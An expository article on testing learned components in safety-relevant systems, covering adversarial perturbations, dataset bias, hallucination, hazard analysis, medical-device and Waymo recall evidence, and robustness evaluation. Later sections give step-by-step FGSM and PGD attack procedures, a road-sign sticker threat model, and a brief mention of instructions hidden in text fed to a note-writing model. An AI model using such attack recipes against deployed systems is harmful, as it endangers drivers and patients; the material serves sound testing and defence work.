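# Testing and repairing machine-learning components in safety-relevant software: crafted perturbations, dataset bias and hallucination

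## What the three weaknesses are and why ordinary software testing misses them

In machine learning, a training procedure derives a program's behaviour from examples instead of a programmer writing rules. An ML component is the part of a software system built this way, together with the code that prepares its input and interprets its output. Such components now detect pedestrians for cars, mark suspicious areas on medical scans and draft clinical notes. They can fail in three ways that ordinary software does not. A small, deliberately chosen change to the input can make them err, their training data can misrepresent the cases they later process, and those that generate text or images can produce false content.

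Whether such an error matters for safety depends on how the output is used. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour", where harm means injury or damage to people's health. Software is safety-relevant when a wrong output can contribute to such harm. A network that reads numbers in a photo archive becomes safety-relevant when a car uses it to read speed limits. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, thought this definition too narrow for learned components, because a driver who overestimates an assistance system may stop watching the road even when nothing in the system malfunctions.

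### How a neural network works

Most of the components at issue are neural networks, which are chains of simple calculations arranged in layers. An image enters as a list of numbers, one brightness value for each pixel and colour. Each unit of the first layer, called a neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For example, if a neuron has weights of 2 and −3 and a constant of 0.1, inputs of 0.5 and 0.2 give a sum of 0.5, so the output is also 0.5. If the second input rises to 0.5, the sum falls to −0.4 and the output is zero.

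Each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes an image classifier in which the early layers pick out edges and colours and the later ones combine these into noses, wheels or headlights. The last layer produces a number, called the class score, for each possible answer, and the program around the network reports the class with the highest score.

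The network learns its weights in training rather than having a programmer write them. Training starts from arbitrary values and runs labelled examples through the network. A cost function measures how far the scores are from the correct labels, the backpropagation algorithm calculates how the cost would change if each weight moved slightly, and gradient descent shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the cost. After many repetitions, the developers freeze the weights and apply the network to new inputs. A language model has the same basic design, but its classes are words or pieces of words. The program picks a high-scoring one, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

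Developers divide their examples before they begin. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, distinguish training data, from which the network learns; validation data, which developers use to tune the settings of the learning algorithm; and test data, which they hold back to check the finished model. The survey also gives a definition of correctness that will be useful further on. Let D be the distribution of future inputs, h(x) the model's answer for input x, and c(x) the true answer. Then

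E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)], with x drawn from D.

Developers can't test a model on future inputs, so they estimate E(h) by the share of test examples that the model gets right. Almost everything that follows depends on what they can conclude from that estimate.

### Three weaknesses, three causes

A crafted perturbation, or adversarial perturbation, is a change to an input chosen to make the model err, usually so small that a person would still give the right answer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took photographs that the image classifier AlexNet had labelled correctly and altered them until it labelled every one an ostrich. The average change was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, too little for a viewer to notice. The choice of change matters much more than its size. In tests on handwritten digits, about half the images were still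 classified correctly after random noise had made them almost unreadable, but none were after chosen changes roughly a sixteenth as strong.

Dataset bias, which can arise without an adversary, is a systematic difference between the training data and the cases the system will have to handle. The difference can lie in who or what the data include, how people labelled them, or which accidental cues predict the label. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) gives the example of a network trained on traffic-sign images from a place where it rarely snows, then used to recognise the same signs in a snowstorm. If the test images come from the same collection, they have the same gap, so the test score does not reveal it.

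Hallucination is generated content that is false or unsupported by the input, and that the system presents as correct. In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific text. When asked to draft a paper on creating avatars, it cited a nonexistent paper and attributed it to a real researcher in the field. Such errors occur because the model generates a likely continuation whether or not there is evidence for it. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, calls the word "appalling", arguing that it treats software as a person and makes plain errors sound like quirks. She has a point, but the term is now established in the literature.

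Each cause raises a different question for an engineer (who can alter the input, where the data came from, what the output is based on), but some failures have more than one cause. Spam filtering is the oldest example. A learned filter picks up that certain words appear mostly in legitimate mail, although the words themselves don't make a message legitimate. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, note that spammers insert such words. The attacker is exploiting a bias in the data, so better data would help against both the bias and the attack.

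A case that is harder to classify comes from the experiments of Pei and colleagues on a self-driving platform. Their search program found a road image for which the network correctly steered left, and a slightly darker version for which it steered right, into the guardrail. The darker image could count as a crafted perturbation, because a program searched for it much as an attacker would. One could equally well blame training data with too few dim scenes, since dusk also darkens images. The classification matters less than the risk estimate that goes with it, because an attacker can present the bad case every time, while natural conditions produce it at some rate that one can try to measure. Hallucination overlaps with dataset bias in a similar way, since a model may make things up most often on subjects that its training data covered thinly or wrongly.

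### Where the subject came from

By 2004, researchers had noted that spammers could beat simple learned filters by adding innocent words. Many still hoped that more complex classifiers would resist such attacks. In a 2013 paper, Biggio and colleagues used the classifier's own gradients to search for inputs that would evade it, and showed that detectors of malicious PDF files, including those built on neural networks, were easy to evade.

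In December of the same year, Szegedy and colleagues gave "adversarial examples" their name. They constructed one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. Some of these inputs also fooled networks that had a different design or were trained on separate data. In their tests across digit classifiers with different designs, between 2% and 87% of the examples made for one model also fooled another. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore offers only partial protection.

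*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simple explanation. A neuron adds up many weighted inputs. If an attacker shifts each of n inputs by a tiny amount ε, in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the sum moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. For 100,000 inputs and a shift of 0.007 in each, that comes to 700 times the average weight. No single pixel changes visibly, but the changes all push the sum the same way. On this account, simpler linear models share the weakness, so it does not depend on anything exotic about deep networks. The paper also compared good test results to a Potemkin village, because a model can do well on naturally occurring data without having learned the true concept.

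Software engineers began testing deep networks in earnest in 2017 with DeepXplore, which its developers described as the first framework for systematically testing such systems with access to their internals. It ran several networks built for the same task on the same input and treated disagreement as a sign that at least one was wrong, so people did not have to label each input by hand. It found thousands of erroneous behaviours across 15 models. Work on testing machine learning in general is older. Zhang and colleagues trace it to 2007, though 85% of the papers they collected appeared from 2016 on.

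### Three assumptions that fail

One assumption of conventional assurance, seldom stated because it is so familiar, is that a specification determines the correct output for each input. ISO 26262 assumes that developers specify a component's behaviour fully and then verify each refinement against that specification. In a learned component, the training set takes the specification's place, and Salay and colleagues point out that a training set is necessarily incomplete. They also discuss a deeper difficulty, which is that a complete specification may be impossible to write. For example, it is hard to state a rule that covers everything a pedestrian can look like. Partial rules are possible, such as their example that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. That rule would let a program reject some false detections, but it isn't enough to identify a pedestrian.

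Testers of machine-learning components lack a reliable test oracle, a way to determine whether an output is right. In practice the labelled data serve as the oracle, and *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) cautions that the data do not always represent the problem correctly. In ordinary software, a single wrong output shows a defect, but a learned model has an expected error rate, so one error may fall within that rate.

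Another assumption is that tests which run all the code have exercised the program's behaviour. Testers of ordinary programs measure which lines and branches their tests have run, because a fault in a line that never ran will stay hidden. A neural network's code is a short loop of multiplications, additions and comparisons with zero, and every image runs through all of it. The two-input neuron above gave 0.5 in one case and zero in the other with the same code. For most of the systems Pei and colleagues tested, one randomly picked input covered 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

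As a substitute, they proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. Later tools built on the idea, including DeepTest, which transforms road images. It is unclear whether the measure tracks what testers care about. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022), which proposes a rival testing method, reports scepticism about whether raising neuron coverage is a meaningful goal. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier found that random combinations of neurons were as easy to interpret as individual ones, which suggests that the single neuron may be the wrong thing to count. In their 2019 comparison with traditional testing, Zhang and colleagues listed the criterion for adequate testing of learned models as "unknown".

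Finally, conventional debugging assumes that developers can trace a fault to a place in the program and correct it there. That place may be a data file. Shaw recalls the flawed configuration file that the security company CrowdStrike distributed in July 2024, which brought down 8.5 million Windows systems. The company identified the flaw within hours and sent out a corrected file. When a model misclassifies a pedestrian, there is no such file or line to correct. The learning program may be free of bugs, and the error may come from the combined effect of many training examples on millions of weights. Zhang and colleagues add that the data, the learning program and the software library beneath it can each contribute, and that errors may grow or cancel as they pass through the system.

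Retraining, the obvious remedy, changes all the weights. Salay and colleagues observe that training can produce a different solution even when the data stay the same, and that slightly different data can change the network's internal structure arbitrarily. This makes it hard to debug a model or to reuse its safety assessment for the next version.

More ordinary testing techniques still work on learned components than the list of failures might suggest. Of the 34 techniques that the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 lists for individual software units, about 40% do not apply, by the same researchers' count, while others carry over directly or need adapting. Boundary-value tests, for instance, still work because they treat the component as a closed box. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) lists several newer standards written for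 AI and autonomous systems, among them ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles. They all presuppose identified hazards, requirements, metrics and traceable evidence, but that evidence still has to be produced.

### What happens to the evidence

In engineering, trust means reliance justified by evidence. Shaw takes a similar view, replacing "correctness" with the degree of confidence that software is fit for its purpose, and asking developers to decide for each project how much confidence each important property needs. She also argues that because generative AI is statistical, any assurance about its results can only be a statement of probability. For a classifier, that statement is usually the test score, which estimates E(h), and each of the three weaknesses undermines this score in a different way.

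With a crafted perturbation, someone chooses the input instead of drawing it from D. One digit classifier tested by Szegedy and colleagues misread only 1.64% of its test images, but chosen distortions averaging 0.058 on the 0-to-1 scale reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. The two results are compatible because the first measures average performance and the second measures performance against an opponent. The class scores don't reveal these errors either. In one experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

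When a dataset is biased, the test examples come from the wrong distribution or carry the wrong labels, so the test score doesn't accurately estimate how the component will perform in use. Suppose 2% of the test images show heavy rain and a network fails on half of those. These failures lower the overall score by only one percentage point, but the network will fail more often in a car sold in a rainy region. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating how safety-relevant components perform, gives separate probabilistic guarantees for separate situations, so that the result for clear weather cannot hide the result for rain.

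Hallucination is hard to test for because there is no single correct output c(x) against which a program could compare the generated one. Many different clinical notes would be acceptable for the same consultation, and many more would be subtly wrong. A specific, well-formed sentence about a patient's medication used to be some evidence that its writer had looked at the chart, but a language model can produce the same sentence without seeing a chart. A doctor who wants to verify the note has to check each statement against the record, which takes up some of the time the software was meant to save.

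## Deciding which failures matter in a given system

A test score weights every error equally, although some are harmless and others can kill. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey of programs that monitor learned components in operation, mentions an emergency braking system that stops the car when it identifies a pedestrian and slows it slightly when it identifies a moving vehicle. If such a system mistakes a pedestrian for a vehicle, the car slows when it should stop, but mistaking a van for a lorry doesn't affect how the car responds. Two classifiers with the same test score can therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Before deciding what to measure, an engineer has to find out which errors lead to harm and who or what could cause those errors.

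### From hazards to model errors

In a hazard analysis, the engineer first lists the ways the whole vehicle, device or program could hurt someone, then the wrong actions (system-level failures) that would cause that harm, and finally the outputs of the ML component that could trigger those actions. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) requires this analysis to produce concrete failure conditions, such as "the camera reports no pedestrian for a full second while one is crossing ahead" rather than "the camera is inaccurate".

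Established tools work well for analysing failures at the system level. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, engineers apply guide words such as "none", "late" or "too much" to each function. For braking, this identifies failures such as "braking comes late" and "the car brakes for no reason". The survey on safety monitoring describes how Machin and colleagues used a version of HAZOP to find safety objectives in everyday language, which they then rewrote as formal conditions on quantities that a monitoring program can observe. This rewriting is the hard part for learned perception, because an objective such as "do not hit pedestrians" has to become a statement about the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity.

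The survey considers Classification Failure Mode Effects Analysis a promising approach. It adapts failure-mode analysis, in which engineers list the ways a part can fail and trace the effects of each. A classifier with ten classes can mistake one class for another in 90 ways, and engineers can grade each mistake by what the system would do next. This only works if the model has an output to grade. Salay and colleagues recommended in 2017 that ISO 26262 allow learned models only as components, because using a single network to turn camera images into steering commands rules out most system-safety techniques.

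Even with a clear failure condition, the engineer still needs a numerical limit on how often the component may fail. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) observed in *The missing link* that safety cases for automated driving state their requirements for the whole vehicle, while proposals for perception components state performance for the component alone, with no argument to connect the two. Suppose, for example, that a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needs about 14 metres to stop, which leaves 16 metres, or 1.2 seconds, before the brakes must take effect. If the computer and the brakes take half a second to respond, about 0.67 seconds remain to recognise the pedestrian in the camera images. At 30 frames a second that is 20 frames, so the car can still stop in time if it misses the pedestrian in one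 frame, but not if it misses them in all 20.

The usual test score counts single images, so the engineer has to test on whole encounters to estimate the chance of 20 consecutive misses. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and a model that misses a person in dark clothing will probably miss the same person a thirtieth of a second later. A model that misses 10% of frames can therefore miss 20 in a row far more often than once in 10²⁰ encounters, which would be the rate if the misses were independent.

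How rarely the camera must fail in this way depends on the rest of the vehicle. Let e be the number of such encounters per hour of driving, p the chance that the camera recognises the pedestrian too late, and q the chance that nothing else prevents the collision. Then

collisions per hour = e · p · q.

Suppose an encounter happens once in 1,000 hours, a second sensor catches 99% of the camera's failures, and the developers accept one collision in 10 million hours. Then the camera can fail in up to 1 in 100 encounters. About 300 independent test encounters without a failure would support that figure with 95% confidence. If the second sensor fails in the same fog as the camera, it catches almost none of the camera's failures. The camera's failure rate then has to fall to about 1 in 10,000 encounters, and the developers need about 30,000 test encounters without a failure to support it.

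The acceptable collision rate has to come from outside the calculation. AMLAS lists three sources for it: the performance of an existing system, standards for safety-critical systems, and the views of people who know the setting, including users. For a car, the existing system is usually a human driver.

The properties that are easiest to specify and test may not be the ones that matter most in a given system. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) points out that robustness to small input changes is natural to express mathematically, while application-level requirements are much harder to write down. For example, a perception component should, intuitively, detect everything that affects the car's decisions and nothing else. In the fatal Arizona accident of 2018, an Uber test vehicle did not correctly identify a bicycle as an imminent collision until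 just before impact. Proving that faint pixel noise never changes the network's output would have done little to prevent that accident.

### Three running examples

The analysis comes out differently for different kinds of system, and three of them will serve as examples from here on.

A car's camera recognises traffic signs and pedestrians. The car sets its speed by the signs and brakes for the pedestrians, and no human checks the result in time to intervene. An X-ray tool ranks chest images by urgency. A radiologist still reads every image, so an error changes only the waiting time, which does harm only if the finding is urgent and the queue is long. A language model drafts a clinical note from the recording of a consultation. The doctor corrects and signs the draft, so the dangerous errors are those the doctor misses in details another clinician will act on, such as a dose.

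The table links some of their weaknesses to a hazard. A triggering condition is the circumstance in which a weakness causes an error. The numerical limits are illustrative, except the pedestrian requirement, which follows from the calculation above.

| System | Weakness | Triggering condition | Hazard | Measurable requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road camera | Crafted perturbation | Someone puts a printed sticker on a 30 km/h sign | The car reads 80 and speeds up near a school | With stickers on up to 10% of the sign's face, the car exceeds the true limit on at most 1 in 1,000 approaches |
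| Road camera | Dataset bias | A pedestrian steps out at dusk, and the training images show mostly daylight | The car brakes too late | The camera recognises at least 99% of pedestrians within 0.67 seconds of their coming into view, in daylight, dusk and rain separately |
| X-ray ranking | Dataset bias | A ward uses a portable machine that the training data lacked | A patient with a collapsed lung waits for hours | At least 95% of images showing a collapsed lung reach a radiologist within 30 minutes, for each machine type, sex and age group |
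| Clinical notes | Hallucination | The recording is unclear where the doctor names a dose | Another clinician gives an invented dose | At most 1 in 1,000 signed notes contains a drug, dose or allergy that the consultation does not support |
| Clinical notes | Dataset bias | The patient has an accent that is rare in the training data | The note omits a symptom, and nobody follows it up | For every accent group, the share of omitted symptoms stays within one percentage point of the average |

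Triggering conditions can be ordinary. In January 2026 a driverless car near a school in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. The car's operator, Waymo, reported minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation. The remedy is a better model if the car recognised the child late, or a lower speed if it recognised the child promptly but was driving too fast for a street where children could be hidden from view.

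Each requirement in the table also needs a second requirement that limits the opposite error. A camera that reported a pedestrian in every frame would meet the 99% target but make the car useless and possibly dangerous to the traffic behind it. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which did badly on both kinds of error. More than half of US hospitals had installed it, and it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all inpatients.

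### Stating a threat model

When the triggering condition is a person acting deliberately, the engineer has to write a threat model that states what attackers know, where they can interfere, how much they can change or spend, and what they want.

An attacker may have the network's weights, may only be able to submit inputs and watch the outputs, or may know nothing beyond the type of product. Assuming full knowledge is prudent because anyone can buy a car and try to extract its software. Perturbations made for one network can also fool another, so an attacker may not need access to the original network.

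An attacker's access determines which inputs they can alter. Someone on the pavement can change a road sign but not the pixel values inside the car, whereas someone with a login to a hospital's image archive can change the pixels of an X-ray directly. Patients can give the note-writing model input by speaking, and also in writing if the tool reads referral letters or online forms. The written input could include text that the model treats as an instruction.

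The attacker's budget has two parts. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the test allows, so that an original input x and its altered version x′ must satisfy

d(x, x′) ≤ ε

for some stated measure of distance d. The choice of d matters as much as the size of ε. If d is the largest change to any single pixel, a budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 permits a faint pattern across the whole image but forbids a black sticker, which changes a few pixels by nearly 1. A camera that passes this test may still be helpless against stickers. The other part of the budget consists of money, time and attempts. An attacker who has to drive past a sign to try each design might get through a few dozen, while one with a copy of the network can try millions overnight.

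An attacker may want any error, which is h(x′) ≠ c(x) in the notation of the previous section, or a particular wrong answer t, which is h(x′) = t. A particular error is harder to cause, but the hazard often depends on one. Misreading a 30 sign as 20, for example, only makes the car drive more slowly. With the X-ray tool, the most likely motive may be a clinic's wish to have its own patients seen sooner. The clinic would try to make healthy images look urgent, and each success would delay another patient. Testing only whether disease can be hidden would miss this attack.

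A threat model for the camera might assume an attacker who owns the same model of car and has a copy of its network. The attacker can cover up to a tenth of a sign's face with a printed paper sticker, cannot touch the target cars or their software, and wants passing cars to read a higher speed limit. A tester can turn each of these assumptions into a setting of the attack program. Tests of the whole vehicle would check whether the sticker still works as distance and angle change.

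### When nobody is attacking

For some systems, the engineer will find no plausible attacker. An outsider has little reason to interfere with a note-writing tool that processes only recordings from the doctor's own room and whose notes affect nobody's income. The engineer can then give attack tests a low priority, though they are still an easy way to look for weak spots.

The other tests are still needed, because dirt on a lens, a noisy consulting room or a new X-ray machine can cause failures without an attacker. Passing an attack test doesn't show that a system can handle these conditions. Fog, for example, changes most pixels in an image by far more than a typical ε, so it lies outside the set of changes that the test explored. Dataset bias can cause errors even on a clear image if it shows a kind of patient missing from the training data. The error will recur with every similar patient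 at every hospital that uses the tool, whereas a sticker affects only one road.

Public documents suggest that developers of medical AI report little about bias or the people studied. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by 2023. The documents include the demographic characteristics of the people studied for only 31 devices, and an assessment of bias for only 60. Some developers may have done this work without publishing it, but a hospital choosing a device can't tell whether they did.

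The judgement that nobody would attack the system can also become outdated. If an insurer began to base payments on the diagnoses in the notes, someone would have a reason to influence those diagnoses.

### What medical incident reports can tell an engineer

Field reports can reveal failures that the hazard analysis missed, but they are much less useful for estimating how often failures happen.

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the device's software would use a machine-learning algorithm. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received seven unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in the roughly three years before the change, and unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events after it. According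 to these reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in cases where the system allegedly showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Two patients who had strokes are suing, and Reuters could not verify their allegations. Acclarent says in court filings that it only distributed the system and did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and the device in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system, its AI and the alleged injuries.

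The rise from eight reports to 100 does not establish that events became more frequent, because nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many operations used the device in each period. The period after the change is only slightly longer than the one before, so one would expect about a dozen reports at a constant rate, but sales may have grown and reporting habits may have changed. *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, the FDA's description of its database of such reports, states that the data alone cannot establish how often events occur, whether their rate has changed, or whether one device does worse than another. Elsewhere the FDA calls the system passive surveillance, which means that it depends on what manufacturers, hospitals and patients send in. Some events go unreported, and some reports are incomplete, unverified or biased.

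The reports don't establish causes either, since the circumstances may be unverified and the manufacturer may never have examined the device. Acclarent described TruDi's learned part as identifying segments of the patient's anatomy and calculating a path between two points, so it may not be the part that tracks the instruments. In October 2025 Integra also began a recall because, according to the FDA (2025), certain revisions of an instrument adapter, used with certain revisions of the patient tracker, may leave the system short of its specified accuracy. Mismatched hardware could therefore produce the same symptom as a bad model. To tell these causes apart, investigators would need the software version, hardware revisions and position logs for each operation, as well as the number of operations without incident.

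Recalls are firmer evidence than incident reports, because a manufacturer has acknowledged a problem. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them, counting each recall once for every device it covered. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. The researchers did not separate faults in the learned model from faults in the rest of the device, and 13 of the recalls concerned biochemical hazards, which are unlikely to come from a model.

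They also found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the figure for all devices that took the same regulatory route. That comparison is weak because many AI devices reached the market only recently. A device cleared in 2023 had little time for a late recall before the search ended in November 2024, so most recalls were bound to be early. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for manufacturer type, clearance year and specialty. The analysis did not adjust for how widely hospitals used each device, and heavier use gives faults more chances to surface.

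Few developers have measured what happens to patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched public records for all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 to registered trials and only 3 to an evaluation of patient-centred outcomes, such as deaths, serious illness or readmissions. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for patient outcomes. The X-ray tool, for example, could rank images almost perfectly and still help nobody if the radiologists clear the whole queue within the hour. The review may have missed companies' unpublished studies, and it had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the gap may be common to medical devices in general. A missing trial also doesn't show that a device is harmful.

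### A recall of driving software

Recall reports for automated vehicles can be more useful to an engineer because they describe both the faulty behaviour and the correction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which Waymo submitted in December 2025, covers 3,067 of the company's driving systems. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm sometimes set off again too early.

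Waymo traced the behaviour to a combination of old and new software. The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. A release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users, and some cars then determined that they were in the bus's way and moved on. The cars had detected the bus, so better recognition would not have helped, and either part might well have passed a separate test. The corrected software no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November and reported 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

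Here, at least, there is a mileage estimate. NHTSA (2025) put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week, so 12 citations over seven weeks come to roughly one per 1.2 million miles. Even this rate is a poor measure of the risk, because police don't cite every violation and the relevant denominator is how often the cars met a stopped school bus, which can't be worked out from mileage.

The problem continued after the correction. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus's signals were active. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, reports that the assistant answered "No" and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. A hazard analysis that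 treated the remote assistant as a reliable safeguard would have set q too low. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in November NHTSA began to examine whether the recall remedy had been adequate, because most of the known incidents came after it. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

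## Testing a model with crafted perturbations

A tester has to search for the worst small change to find out whether one can fool a model, because random changes reveal very little. Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds the products. Raising every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering every input with a negative weight by 0.01 increases the score by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by √1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.03. If the correct class leads by 0.5, the chosen change can reverse the decision, but a tester could try random changes for years without seeing an error.

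The advantage of a chosen perturbation over random noise grows with the square root of the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, so the advantage is almost 400-fold. Training on random noise also protects poorly against chosen perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on noisy images, and chosen perturbations still caused errors on 86.2% and 90.4% of the test images, about as many as without noisy training.

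### Attacks that follow the gradient

In a linear model, the signs of the weights give the worst direction. For a neural network, backpropagation supplies it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the cost changes with each pixel instead of each weight. The one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

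Here L is the cost, y the correct label, and ∇ₓL the gradient, a list of the rates at which the cost changes with each pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. In practice the attack takes four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and calculate the cost for the correct label.
2. Use backpropagation to find, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower that cost.
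3. Move every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the cost, without leaving the range from 0 to 1.
4. Run the altered image through the network and check the label.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a simple linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%. A perturbation of that size would badly distort a photograph, but digit images are almost purely black and white, so people can still read them.

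For a linear classifier, the one-step formula gives the most damaging change within the budget, but for a neural network it only approximates that change. A ReLU network behaves linearly only within small regions of its input space, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that original images and their FGSM versions lie in different regions. The paper also reports more bends in the network's response along the attack direction than along random ones, and presents this as refuting the assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation. An attacker who calculates the gradient once and then takes a large step may therefore be following a direction that is no longer the most damaging.

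Projected gradient descent, or PGD, therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) ).

The step size α is smaller than ε, and P, the projection, moves any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge. (The attack climbs the cost. It gets its name from descending on the cost's negative.)

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
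2. Calculate the gradient there and move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the cost.
3. Apply the projection, so that no pixel differs from the original by more than ε or leaves the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically 20 to 100 times, and record a success if the label becomes wrong.
5. Start again from other random points, and count the image as fooled if any run succeeds.

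Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.500 and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. If a step would take the pixel to 0.537, the projection sets it to 0.531. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer t, such as 80 for a 30 sign, changes step 2 to lower the loss for t instead of raising the loss for y.

### What a sound test reports

Before running any attack, the tester fixes the distance measure and the budget. The most common measure, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single number in the image. Another, ℓ₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a small colour image with 3,072 numbers, an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5 allows a change of 0.009 in every number, or 0.5 in just one. Results for different measures or budgets are not comparable. It is useful to repeat the test at several budgets, because the model that does better at one budget may do worse at another.

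Robust accuracy is then the share of test images that the model labels correctly and that no attack within the budget causes it to mislabel. The rule is strict because a real attacker needs only one method that works. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate the calculation on 50 images in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark with a library of trained models. The model labelled 46 correctly. One attack fooled it on 19 of these and a second fooled it on one of the remaining 27, which left 26 of the 50 images, a robust accuracy of 52%. The same model scores 59.53% on the full test set, which shows that 50 images give only a rough estimate. Even with 1,000 images, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

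Whatever its margin of error, accuracy measured under attack is an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy, because a failed attack may mean either that no harmful change exists or that the attack was too weak to find it. Only a mathematical proof can supply a lower limit. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports 93.96% accuracy under attack for a digit classifier whose developers had proved at least 93.32%, which leaves a gap of only 0.64 percentage points. Most networks are too large or too irregular for such a tight proof, so the tester can only make the attacks stronger.

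Croce and Hein observed that with a fixed step size the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists accuracies for image classifiers under both 100-step PGD and a stronger battery of attacks. The models shown score 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points lower under the battery. The weaker test can also change a ranking. One model led another by 2.4 points under PGD but trailed it by 0.7 under the battery. A difference of 0.7 points on 1,000 images could be chance, but RobustBench ranks the two models in the same order as the battery.

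Ordinary accuracy belongs beside robust accuracy in every report, because it shows how well the model does when nobody attacks.

### AutoAttack

The battery in that comparison was AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed so that testers would not have to tune anything. It combines four attacks:

- **APGD with the usual cost.** This version of PGD starts with a large step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step and returns to the best point so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the cost, or if progress has stalled.
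- **APGD with a different cost.** It aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- **FAB.** This attack looks for the smallest change that produces an error, instead of the greatest damage within a fixed budget.
- **Square Attack.** It makes random changes and keeps those that help. It needs only the model's scores, not its gradients, and tries up to 5,000 altered versions of each image.

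AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 models from published defence papers and in 48 cases found a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the developers had obtained with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

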